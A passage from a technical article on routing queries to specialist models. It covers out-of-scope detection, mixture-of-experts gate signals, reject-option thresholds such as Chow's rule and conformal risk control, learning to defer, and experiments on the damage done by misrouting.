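| Banking, 10 intents | 76.6% | 89.2% | 86.4% | 95.6% |
| Credit cards, 10 intents | 81.0% | 87.5% | 83.9% | 94.6% |
| Banking77, 50 intents | 59.7% | 70.3% | 79.1% | 94.0% |

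In-scope accuracy differs between the tests because Zhang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each, choosing whichever gave the highest sum of the two rates. RoBERTa accepted more of the near-scope queries, and the stricter threshold they required also made it refuse more valid queries.

More in-scope training data didn't solve the problem. With the full training set, RoBERTa became more confident about the near-scope queries as well.

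Shared keywords are only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues took the pairs of banking intents that were confused most often and hid the five words that each pair shared most often. RoBERTa still confused most of the pairs. Hiding the words reduced one query to little more than "my water" followed by a blank, yet RoBERTa assigned it to the intent for checking a bill's balance with a confidence of 0.84. Its softmax had to divide all the probability among ten banking intents, so some of that confidence may come from the lack of a better option.

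Shaheen and Mendelson see a more basic limit in CLINC150. Their gate tracks how a language model's internal features change from layer to layer. They argue that if the differences between intents are finer than the differences between those features, the model has no clear internal boundary for a gate to find.

### Gate weights as a warning signal

A mixture-of-experts model seems to have a built-in test for unfamiliar inputs. If the gating network gives one expert nearly all the weight, the input might be familiar, and if it spreads the weight evenly, the input might be new. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) included this test among 11 baselines for a new detector called GOEN.

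Ray trained a model with five small experts on CIFAR-10 and used one minus the largest gate weight as the sign of unfamiliarity. The outside images were photographs of house numbers, objects from 50 classes unrelated to those in CIFAR-10, and random noise. These are some of the resulting AUCs:

| Detector | House numbers | Other objects | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |
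| Gate weights | 0.721 | 0.644 | 0.749 | 0.705 |
| Softmax confidence, one network | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| GOEN | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

Gate weights ranked second to last among the 12 detectors. They did worse than softmax confidence even on pure noise, which looks nothing like a photograph. The mixture-of-experts model classified 88.4% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, slightly more than the single network, so a generally poor model doesn't explain the result.

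A likely explanation is that the gate learns to divide work among the experts, and an even split doesn't necessarily mean that an image is unfamiliar. A familiar image may suit two experts equally well, while an unfamiliar one may resemble what one expert handles. Softmax outputs also don't show whether all the underlying scores were low. Ray tested only one small model on images, so the numbers don't apply to text, but other studies suggest the same explanation.

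*Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) measured the entropy of the gate weights, $-\sum_i g_i\log g_i$, which is highest when the weights are equal. It was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar images of road scenes. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tested language models and also found this entropy a weak signal. The variance of the gate's scores before softmax was more reliable, and a system can measure it by running the gate several times with random variations.

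*Variational Routing* (2026) tests similar signals on Granite-MoE, using one set of question-answering data as familiar text, another as a near shift, and medical and legal questions as far shifts. It reports that these signals detect unfamiliar queries better than the entropy of the gate weights does. Not every signal taken before softmax works, however. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, the gate was also supposed to learn a temperature that would rise when its routing was uncertain, but it learned to predict a low temperature every time. Builders who already run a mixture-of-experts model could test the variance of its gate scores, but they shouldn't use the gate weights to decide which queries to reject.

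### Training on outside examples

The most direct remedy is to show the gate inputs that it should be unsure about. Hein and colleagues did this with noise images $Z$, adding a second term to the usual training loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{y_i}(x_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\max_k\log p_k(Z)\right].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on the training images. The second penalises confidence on noise and is lowest when every class gets the same probability. In a stronger version, the training program first alters each noise image slightly to make the classifier as confident as possible, then trains on the altered image.

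For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the stronger version of training on noise raised the AUC on house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those in CIFAR-10, the AUC went from 0.856 to 0.852. The share of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly hardly changed. The theorem still applied after this training, and enlarging the noise far enough still produced 99.9% confidence.

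The equivalent for text would be to train on random strings, which would probably teach a gate to reject nonsense but not questions about dogs. Builders need near-scope examples to teach it to reject those, although Larson and colleagues describe out-of-scope training data as expensive and difficult to generate. For a small number of specialists, writing a few hundred near-scope queries by hand is probably still worthwhile, because they target the errors that training on random strings doesn't fix.

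Training on outside examples can also inflate a detector's test scores. GOEN's final stage trained on house numbers and noise, so two of its three test sets contained kinds of image it had already seen. But a version trained only on noise scored 0.922 on house numbers, compared with 0.916 for the default version. Most of GOEN's advantage on house numbers therefore probably came from how it represents images.

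### Distance scores and ensembles

Distance-based scores can guarantee low confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved this for radial basis function networks, which compute each score from the input's similarity to the training examples. Far from those examples, every similarity approaches zero, so the scores become nearly equal and softmax gives each of $K$ classes a probability near $1/K$. But distance is measured in the space the gate works in, so if an encoder places an unmatched query next to a valid one, the gate will still accept it.

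The choice of representation and distance can matter a great deal. In Ray's study, the distance to the nearest neighbours had an average AUC of 0.897, compared with 0.679 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the same network. GOEN also uses a Mahalanobis distance, but combines features from two layers, scales them to a standard length and adds other signals.

Mahalanobis gates also need enough examples to estimate how the data vary. RoBERTa represents a query with 768 numbers, but 15 examples (five for each of three specialists) can show variation in at most 14 directions. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) addresses this with shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance with a simpler one. Builders with few examples should use such a correction or choose a different distance.

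An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and treats disagreement among them as a sign that a query is unfamiliar. This could help with the problem that Hein and colleagues describe, because networks that each become certain far from the training data may still choose different classes. In Ray's study, using five networks instead of one raised the average AUC only from 0.867 to 0.883 and gave worse results on noise. Even this small gain may overstate the benefit of an ensemble, since the single network classified only 87.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and may have been poorly trained. A similar network with dropout, which randomly switches off some units, reached 93.0%.

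Five text gates trained on the same queries have probably all learned to associate "tablets" with health. They would then agree on the query about the dog, and the ensemble would use five times as much computation as a single gate without catching the error.

Giving the classifier a written description of each scope may help more with near-scope queries. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) did this on CLINC150, with a separate category for text "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit". The classifier rejected 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries and only 96 of the 4,500 valid ones. Some errors came from reading queries too literally. It rejected "sorry i missed that" as an apology, although the user wanted the assistant to repeat itself. Others came from the dataset, which labels "give me the weather forecast for today" as out of scope even though weather is one of its 150 intents.

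## Setting the rejection threshold

Raising WideMLP's threshold from 0.75 to 0.99 made it reject 91% of GQR-Bench's unmatched queries instead of 73%, but its accuracy on valid queries fell from 94% to 84%. The better threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how often unmatched queries arrive. Builders can calculate the threshold if they can estimate these quantities. Otherwise, they may prefer to cap the rate of one kind of error and minimize the other.

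### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) treated the machine reading of characters as a decision problem, with a weight for each kind of error, rejection and correct recognition. The rule now known as Chow's rule comes from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose an error costs 1, a refusal costs $c$ and a correct answer costs nothing. If the best specialist has probability $p$ of being correct, forwarding the query costs $1-p$ on average and refusing it costs $c$. The router should therefore forward the query only if

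$$1-p<c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>1-c.$$

If a refusal is a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the router doesn't need to estimate $p$ exactly, only whether it is above or below the threshold. For example, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

The 1970 paper also shows that the error rate follows from the refusal rates alone. If $R(s)$ is the share of queries that the router refuses at threshold $s$, the share that it forwards wrongly at threshold $\tau$ is

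$$E(\tau)=\int_\tau^1(1-s)\,dR(s).$$

For example, if lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 lets through another 100 queries, between 10 and 20 of them should be errors, since each has a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 of being correct. An operator could estimate the error rate this way from live traffic, without labelling any queries.

Both results require accurate probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. If the probabilities were accurate, at most 1% of the queries forwarded at a threshold of 0.99 would be errors. WideMLP's detailed results on GQR-Bench imply that at least 12% of the queries it forwarded at this threshold went to a specialist that shouldn't have received them. WideMLP had trained only on valid queries, so its scores couldn't reflect that 60% of the test queries would be unmatched.

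*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) also uses a learned threshold for each class. Separate thresholds could help a router whose health scores are consistently too high, but the builders need enough test queries for each specialist to set them. Šléher and colleagues use a single threshold for WideMLP, citing earlier work in which class-specific thresholds were no better than a well-chosen global one.

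### Different costs for different errors

Chow's rule charges the same for every error, but sending a legal question to the finance model may do less harm than sending it a question it was never meant to receive. Suppose misrouting costs $m$, false acceptance costs $f$ and false rejection costs $r$, while correct routing and correct abstention cost nothing. Let $q$ be the probability that the query is unmatched and $p$ the probability that the top-ranked specialist is the right one. The remaining probability, $1-p-q$, belongs to the other specialists. The router should forward the query if

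$$m(1-p-q)+fq<r(1-q).$$

This is the refusal rule from *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, with $q$ in place of the ratio $P_{out}/P_{in}$. With $m=1$, $f=3$ and $r=0.4$, two queries with the same $p$ can need different decisions. If $p=0.80$ and $q=0.05$, the expected loss is 0.30 for forwarding and 0.38 for refusing, so the router should forward the query. If $p=0.80$ and $q=0.15$, the expected loss is 0.50 for forwarding and 0.34 for refusing, so it should refuse. With these values of $m$, $f$ and $r$, the router should refuse any query with more than about a 12% chance of being unmatched, no matter how clearly one specialist stands out.

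If misrouting and false acceptance each have a loss of 1 and every refusal has a loss of $c$, the comparison becomes Chow's rule again. Assigning a loss to every refusal makes sense when the fallback is a person, whose time costs money even if the router was right to refuse.

### The cost of a stricter WideMLP

Builders can avoid estimating probabilities by measuring error rates at several thresholds and choosing the one with the lowest overall loss. ROC-based rules work this way, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes them as equivalent to Chow's rule in theory and better on real data.

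Suppose a router with WideMLP's published error rates receives 10,000 queries, of which 1,000 are unmatched and 9,000 are in scope. At a threshold of 0.75, it wrongly accepts 26.67% of the unmatched queries (about 267) and fails on 6.33% of the in-scope ones (about 570). At 0.99, it wrongly accepts about 88 unmatched queries and fails on about 1,396 in-scope ones. The stricter threshold therefore prevents 179 false acceptances but adds 826 in-scope failures. It is better only if a false acceptance does more than $826/179\approx4.6$ times as much harm as an in-scope failure.

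This break-even point depends heavily on the share of unmatched queries, $\pi$. If the stricter threshold lowers in-scope accuracy by $\Delta a$ and raises rejection accuracy by $\Delta b$, the break-even ratio is

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\Delta a}{\Delta b}.$$

| Unmatched share of 10,000 queries | False acceptances, 0.75 → 0.99 | In-scope failures, 0.75 → 0.99 | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
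| 1% | 27 → 9 | 627 → 1,535 | 51 |
| 10% | 267 → 88 | 570 → 1,396 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 1,334 → 438 | 317 → 776 | 0.5 |

An internal company tool whose users know what it is for might be close to the first row, where the stricter threshold would refuse or misroute about 50 more valid queries for each false acceptance it prevented. For a public chat box where people type whatever they like, the stricter threshold could be worthwhile even if a false acceptance were only slightly more than half as bad as an in-scope failure.

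At 0.90, the published setting between 0.75 and 0.99, the router would make about 196 false acceptances and 818 in-scope failures if 10% of queries were unmatched. Of the three settings, 0.75 is best if a false acceptance is less than 3.5 times as harmful as an in-scope failure, 0.90 is best if it is between 3.5 and 5.3 times as harmful, and 0.99 is best above that. If it is 5 times as harmful, 0.90 is the best choice, although 0.99 is also better than 0.75.

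The in-scope failures include both misroutings and refusals, which the published rates don't separate. Raising the threshold never changes which specialist ranks first, so it can't create a misrouting. It can only turn correct routings and misroutings into refusals. If a misrouting is worse than a refusal, the stricter threshold is therefore better than it looks in the table. For example, if it turned 200 misroutings into refusals and a misrouting were twice as bad as a refusal, the break-even ratio at 10% would fall from 4.6 to 3.5 refusals per false acceptance.

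The benefit of a stricter threshold also depends on the kind of unmatched query. WideMLP already rejected 92.91% of web questions at 0.75, and the stricter setting raised this only to 99.16%. For Slovak hate speech, the rejection rate rose from 47.34% to 80.60%. The break-even ratio at 10% would be about 13 if all the unmatched queries were like the web questions, and about 2.5 if they were all like the Slovak posts. Builders should therefore measure these rates on unmatched queries from their own traffic before choosing a threshold.

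### Capping false acceptances

The harm from a refusal and the harm from a wrong answer are often hard to measure in the same units. For example, it isn't obvious how many refused customers are as bad as one answer about a dog's medicine from a model built for human medicine. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative that doesn't require builders to put a number on the harm of a refusal. They set a maximum error rate among accepted inputs, then accept as many inputs as possible within it. They can also fix the share of inputs to accept and minimise the errors among them.

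*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) uses limits that suit a scope gate more directly. The builders choose the maximum share of unmatched inputs the router may accept and the minimum share of in-scope inputs it must accept. The router then makes as few errors as possible within those limits. The best rule still combines the risk of a wrong selection with the evidence that an input is unmatched, as it does when costs are known.

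Sometimes no threshold can meet both a target for in-scope accuracy and a limit on false acceptances. At a threshold of 0.90, WideMLP had an in-scope accuracy of 90.91% and accepted 19.61% of the unmatched queries. At 0.99, its accuracy fell to 84.49% and it accepted 8.75%. It therefore probably has no threshold that gives 90% in-scope accuracy with only 10% false acceptances, and builders who need both would have to improve the classifier.

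Kim and Kim (2018), in *Joint Learning of Domain Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection with Dynamic Class Weighting*, aimed to maximise accuracy while keeping the false acceptance rate at or below a target. They used requests from users of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. One task was to assign each request to one of 21 domains, such as weather or bookings, or to reject it if, like "Oh no nothing", it belonged to none. The other task had 1,500 skills, which are domains that outside developers build.

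They built the cap into training. The loss gives in-scope requests a weight of $2-\lambda$ and unmatched ones a weight of $\lambda$, which starts at 1. After each pass through the training data, the program measures the false acceptance rate on a separate development set. If the rate exceeds the cap, the program raises $\lambda$ by 0.1, which increases the penalty for accepting unmatched requests. Otherwise, it lowers $\lambda$ by the same amount. The steps shrink during training, which moves $\lambda$ towards the smallest value that satisfies the cap.

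| Model | 21 domains, 5% cap | 1,500 skills, 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate detector and classifier | 83.70% | 72.41% |
| Joint model, fixed weights | 88.43% | 74.34% |
| Joint model, adjusted weights | 90.38% | 77.32% |

The accuracies given here are overall accuracies for the best version of each model. Without a cap, a joint model had an accuracy of 91.06% on the 21 domains and a false acceptance rate of 9.75%. Training for the cap roughly halved the false acceptances and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the weights were fixed and only the threshold enforced the cap, accuracy fell by almost three points. Builders who have unmatched training examples should probably train for the cap as well as adjust the threshold.

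The table also supports making both decisions in one model, since the joint models were more accurate at the same false acceptance rate. But the separate classifier was trained only on in-scope requests, while the joint models' classifiers were also trained on unmatched ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining the decisions.

Kim and Kim set the final thresholds on the test data so that every model met the cap exactly. That makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how well a threshold chosen in advance would keep to the cap on new requests.

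### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold from labelled examples and guarantees the average error rate on new ones. It works with any score, even an inaccurate one. Suppose the builders want to accept at most 5% of unmatched queries and have collected 99 of them. They calculate

$$j=\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor=\lfloor100\times0.05\rfloor=5,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ is the cap. They then set the threshold at the fifth-highest score among the 99 and forward only queries that score above it, so at most four of the 99 pass.

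The guarantee follows from how the queries rank by score. If a new unmatched query comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking. It passes only if it is among the top five, so its probability of passing is at most 5%. With fewer than 19 examples, $j$ is zero and the router has to refuse every query.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses the same method to decide when a language model should submit its answer to a reasoning problem. With 300 calibration problems and a target of 6.5%, $j$ is 19. At most 18 wrong answers may pass in calibration, and the expected rate of wrong submissions on new problems is at most $19/301$, or 6.31%. The rate is calculated over all problems, including those on which the model submits nothing.

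This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the builders might have drawn, so the router they get from their own set may accept unmatched queries at a higher rate. In the example with 99 queries, there is about a 9% chance that the router's true acceptance rate for unmatched queries is above 8%.

A stricter method called Learn Then Test limits this risk. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it to keep the error rate below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The method tests the hypothesis that the error rate at a given threshold is above $\alpha$, and accepts the threshold only if the data give enough evidence against that hypothesis. The builders can start with the strictest threshold and loosen it until the test fails. To be 95% sure of staying within a 5% cap, they could let through only one of the 99 unmatched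 queries, instead of four. With more examples, they would have to reject fewer valid queries to get this assurance.

One of the language models compared in the same study used only a few distinct levels when stating its confidence in words, so the error rate changed in large steps as the threshold moved. A router that asks a language model for its confidence may have the same problem, and its builders may have to settle for a much stricter threshold than they need.

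A guarantee on errors doesn't ensure that the router accepts many queries. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) calculates the minimum share that any system must refuse. If a fraction $\mu$ of its answers would be wrong without refusals, and at most $\alpha$ of those it gives may be wrong, it must refuse at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

On a task of finding names in text, a 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 0.24, so it had to refuse at least 15.6% of inputs to keep errors to 10% of the answers it gave. A 3-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 0.42 and had to refuse at least 35.6%. These minimums assume that the system refuses only wrong answers. If its score does not help identify wrong answers, the only rule certain to meet the limit is to refuse every input.

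### When the query mix changes

Conformal guarantees assume that calibration queries and new queries are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Traffic can violate this assumption.

A guarantee that false acceptances stay below 1% of all queries can fail if the share of unmatched queries rises. At a threshold of 0.99, WideMLP's false acceptances would make up about 0.9% of all queries if 10% were unmatched, but 4.4% if half were. Builders can avoid this by calibrating on unmatched queries alone, as in the example with 99. The guarantee then covers the share of unmatched queries that the router accepts, which doesn't depend on how many arrive.

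The kind of unmatched query may also change, and calibrating on unmatched queries alone doesn't help with that. At a threshold of 0.90, WideMLP accepted 4.4% of the web questions, so builders calibrating on those questions could have chosen 0.90 to meet a 5% cap. At the same threshold, it accepted 43% of the Slovak hate speech. Even with a correct calculation, the 5% guarantee would have covered only queries like the web questions used for calibration.

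If the builders know which kinds of unmatched query to expect, they can find a threshold for each kind and use the strictest. The average cap then holds for any mixture of those kinds, although the router will refuse more valid queries. The cap isn't guaranteed to hold for kinds the builders didn't foresee, so operators need to keep labelling a sample of recent traffic and recalculating the threshold. The sample needs to include queries the router refused, because false rejections don't appear among accepted queries.

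### Learning which specialist was right

Learning to defer trains the gate on the specialists' measured competence instead of subject labels. In the original setting, a classifier either answers or passes the input to a human expert. With several specialists, each training query has a record of which ones were right. If the specialists cover law, finance and health, the record might be (1, 0, 0) for the landlord question and (1, 1, 0) for the question about tax on an inherited house. The gate learns to estimate the probability that each specialist is right, which Chow's rule uses.

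*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) shows that a system with its own classifier and several experts does best to use whichever is most likely to be right. This rule always picks the classifier or an expert, so it isn't a scope gate by itself. Builders can add a reject option by refusing when the highest probability of being right is no more than $1-c$. The probability estimates then need to be accurate, because estimates that are all too high can still rank the options correctly but make the system answer when it should refuse.

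The usual softmax method gives poor estimates. It puts the possible answers and the option to defer into one softmax, and when the expert is right, training rewards both the correct answer and deferral. The two rewards compete for the same probability. If the expert is right with probability $P$, the ideal output for deferral is

$$d=\frac{P}{1+P},\qquad\text{so}\qquad P=\frac{d}{1-d}.$$

An expert who is always right should therefore get exactly $d=0.5$. But the network can output 0.6, which would mean that the expert is right 150% of the time.

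Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, tested the softmax method on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the ten classes and 20% of the time on the others. The method estimated a probability above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. After they capped these values at 1, the average calibration error was still 7.58%. A router that applied Chow's rule to these estimates would accept every image with a value above 1, whatever its threshold.

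Replacing the softmax with one-vs-all outputs, which use a separate sigmoid for each option, reduced the calibration error to 3.01% without lowering accuracy. The output for the expert is trained only on whether the expert was right, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

With several experts, an error in one softmax output also spoils the other estimates, because

$$P_j=\frac{d_j}{1-\sum_k d_k}.$$

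Suppose the outputs for law, finance and health are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The estimated probabilities are then 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. If the health output is wrongly given as 0.2 instead, the estimate for law rises to 1.00, even though the legal model has not changed.

Verma and colleagues tested this with four simulated experts, one of whom always guessed. As the other three improved, the softmax method's estimates for the guesser became less accurate, while the one-vs-all method's did not. In another test with up to 20 identical experts, the average calibration error was about 2% for one-vs-all and 4.5% for softmax. With 20 experts, however, the softmax system made more accurate decisions despite its worse calibration.

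They also used conformal methods to choose a set of experts, and took the majority vote of that set as the answer. When only one or two of ten experts were reliable, this was around 90% accurate, compared with less than 80% for always asking the top five. A router could similarly send questions that fall between law and finance to both specialists, if the operator can afford to run both.

Adding experts can make a system worse. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated experts on dogs, each with five breeds it knew best, and added them one by one to an image classifier. The experts became more capable as a group, but the system's accuracy fell. The standard training method in effect divides each answer's probability by one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. With three experts who are each right 80% of the time, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 for the two leading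 answers shrink to about 0.18 and 0.09, which makes the answers harder to tell apart.

Their remedy, PiCCE, rewards only one expert per example, the highest-scoring one that was right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that this lowers the scores of the other experts that were right. An expert with a small early lead can then permanently exclude a rare specialist. In a simulation designed to test this, PiCCE never chose the specialist on examples that both could handle, while the paper's new method chose it 99.4% of the time.

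That method uses a softmax for the system's own answers and an independent sigmoid for each expert. With 8, 16 or 32 largely redundant experts on CIFAR-10, its accuracy stayed at about 92%, compared with 91% for the classifier alone. PiCCE stayed at about 86%, and the one-vs-all method lost accuracy as experts were added. The experts in this test were artificial, but the new method also did best in a test with real human annotators.

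Much of this dispute doesn't affect a dispatcher that never answers queries itself, because it has no classifier whose answers could get worse as experts are added. For such a dispatcher, the one-vs-all method and the newer one both reduce to a yes-or-no output for each specialist, trained on whether that specialist was right. This simple design is probably the best place to start when the specialists are already trained.

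Recent work also covers training the router after the specialists are finished. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* includes such two-stage methods and costs that vary by input. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses cases where a few experts are best for most inputs, as the legal model would be if nine queries in ten were about law. A gate could then score well in training while neglecting the other specialists.

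A gate that learns to defer still needs unmatched examples, like the other trained gates, and every specialist should get a zero on them. An operator who also wants to enforce the scope should record a 1 only when the query is in scope and the answer is right.

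## What happens when a specialist receives the wrong query

Every practical threshold lets through some queries that match no specialist, and some valid queries still go to the wrong one. The harm depends on what the specialist can do outside its scope, which depends on its training.

A date specialist trained from scratch only on numeric dates and their written forms can't have learned the capital of France. If asked for it, the specialist will probably output a date or a meaningless string. A legal specialist fine-tuned from a general language model may well answer "Paris", because fine-tuning leaves most of the general model's knowledge in place. In that case, only the router keeps the system within its specialists' fields, so a single false acceptance can produce an answer outside them.

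For a specialist trained from scratch, near-scope queries are probably the most harmful, because the wrong answers look right. A user who asks a date specialist for the capital of France and gets a date will see the error, but a user who asks what 25 October 1917 in Russia was in the modern calendar gets a well-formed date and may not notice that it is 13 days off.

### What narrow models do outside their domain

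Delcourt and colleagues showed that fine-tuning may do little to restrict a general model. They tried several ways of confining Llama 3.2 3B to science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), then tested it on multiple-choice exam questions from all subjects. A refusal counted as a wrong answer, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Method | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences | Other |
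|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 50.7% | 67.0% | 59.4% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 50.3% | 65.8% | 57.3% | 65.0% |
| Instruction to refuse other subjects | 47.6% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| Model classifies each question first | 48.6% | 54.5% | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| Classifier on the model's internal activity | 43.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 4.3% |

The fine-tuned model still answered almost two-thirds of the humanities questions correctly. Only the separate classifier blocked the other subjects, but it also lowered STEM accuracy by seven percentage points. For the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning lowered humanities accuracy from 51.0% to 45.1%, and the classifier lowered STEM accuracy from 38.2% to 20.1%.

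These experiments are small and their results are noisy. The model's social science score appears to have risen by six points when it classified each question first, although a filter that only refuses questions can't increase the number of correct answers. Fine-tuning also failed to improve the STEM score, so it barely produced a specialist. Heavier training on one subject might weaken the model more in others. Delcourt and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yunis and colleagues in which fine-tuning worked better when combined with "circuit breakers", a method that redirects a model's internal representations when it starts to produce unwanted content.

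Some specialists are general models specialized only by a narrow instruction. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether such models accept the queries they are meant for and refuse the rest, in several languages and domains. It found that all of them, even the strongest, were highly unreliable. Changing the prompt substantially improved refusals without any training. Newer models may do better, but an operator shouldn't assume that a model will follow its instruction.

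Evidence about specialists trained from scratch is more limited. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, each on a single domain such as Shakespeare's plays or news about computers. They remark that such a model would be very unlikely to give useful answers on other subjects, but they didn't measure its answers. They did find that the models gave text from other domains much lower probabilities than in-domain text. The models are therefore unlikely to write such text, but this doesn't show how they would respond to a question from another domain.

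The contrast between the two kinds of specialist is partly an inference. Experiments support the claim that fine-tuned models keep their other abilities, but the claim about models trained from scratch rests mainly on the argument that they can't supply facts missing from their training data. Training on a single domain also has a drawback, since the single-domain models performed much worse than the larger general model even in their own domain.

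### Experiments that force misrouting

Researchers can measure the damage from misrouting by making a router choose wrongly on purpose. *Hierarchically Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Robust Traffic Sign Recognition in Complex Driving Scenarios* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system that finds traffic signs in photographs. The paper calls the system a mixture of experts, but its router is a separate small network that examines a reduced copy of each photograph and sends the original to one of three complete detectors, for clear scenes, small distant signs or bad weather.

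Wang and colleagues added random noise to the gate's three scores, so the wrong detector more often got the highest score. They evaluated the results with mAP50–95, which measures how well a system finds each sign, names it and draws a box around it.

| Routing | Gate accuracy | mAP50–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detector every time | 100% | 77.2% |
| Normal gate | 99.2% | 76.8% |
| Moderate noise | 86.5% | 72.9% |
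| Strong noise | 63.7% | 68.1% |

A single detector trained on all three kinds of photograph scored 74.5%. If performance falls linearly between the measured points, the specialists stop outscoring it once gate accuracy drops to about 92%. The system's only remaining advantage would then be that it uses less computation than the single detector, 39% less with normal routing.

Accuracy fell fairly slowly, considering that strong noise sent more than a third of the photographs to the wrong detector. One reason is that all three detectors look for the same 14 classes of sign. Their training also overlapped. The detector for clear scenes had trained on all three kinds of photograph, and the one for bad weather had trained on clear and distant scenes with artificial rain, snow or fog. Noise tends to change the router's closest decisions first, where the second-best detector may be almost as good.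 Misrouting could do more damage in a system divided by subject, because a finance model that receives a medical question has much less relevant training.

In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) forced routing errors in a language model with 746 million parameters and 32 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. They sent every token to experts from the middle of the gate's ranking instead of the top.

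The model's average loss when predicting the next token rose from 3.187 with normal routing to 7.249 with forced misrouting. The typical probability it gave the correct token therefore fell from about one in 24 to one in 1,400.

Teng and colleagues wanted to reduce this damage by changing how the experts are trained. Ordinary load balancing gives the experts similar amounts of work, but it doesn't ensure that they become equally good at it. Their method tracks the loss associated with each expert in each layer and gives high-loss experts more weight in training. It doesn't change how the gate selects experts.

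With this training, loss under forced misrouting rose from 3.182 to 7.071. That increase of 3.889 was 4.3% smaller than the 4.062 increase without the training. The improvement was small, and the misrouted model was still very poor. The method was more useful with normal routing. In a larger model with 10.3 billion parameters, it raised the average score on seven standard tests from 66.3% to 67.7%. In the smaller model, the statistical association between experts and subjects rose by 12.9%, so the experts didn't become more alike.

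These results apply only partly to a dispatcher. The experts in a language model train together, and each does part of a calculation that later layers continue. If the gate selects the wrong experts in an early layer, later layers receive unfamiliar input and may add further errors. A separate legal or medical model completes its own calculation, so a misrouted query doesn't disrupt its internal workings, and the system returns a normal answer from the wrong specialist.

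The test also affected every token, whereas a dispatcher that is right 95% of the time misroutes only one query in 20. Most experts in a language model don't correspond to subjects, so sending a token to a mid-ranked expert isn't like sending a legal question to a doctor. Specialists trained mainly on the inputs they normally receive are poorly prepared for the router's mistakes, and that result probably does carry over to systems of specialist models.

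### The wrong specialist, or no suitable one

In both experiments, a suitable expert existed but the gate did not select it. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) calls this a "routing-induced" failure and distinguishes it from a "coverage-induced" failure, where no suitable specialist exists. In a scope gate, the first corresponds to misrouting and the second to false acceptance.

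Mars gives the example "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?" The words "net" and "load" may lead a router to choose a computer science specialist even if the question is about a fishing net. If the system has a specialist in fishing equipment, better routing can solve the problem. If it doesn't, the router can only choose another unsuitable specialist or abstain.

The January 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Mars draws on research into human experts, who can be confidently wrong about problems that resemble those in their own field but have different causes. Mars argues that specialist models fail in the same way, producing fluent answers that use the right vocabulary but are based on faulty reasoning. The paper also predicts that an expert will do worse on such problems than someone with no training in the field. Builders could test this by giving near-scope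 queries to a specialist and to the general model it came from. If Mars is right, the specialist should make more errors and be more confident in them.

Mars also suggests how to tell the two failures apart. A wrong choice should show up as one specialist with high confidence and an answer that doesn't suit the subject, while a gap in coverage should show up as low scores for every specialist or disagreement among them.

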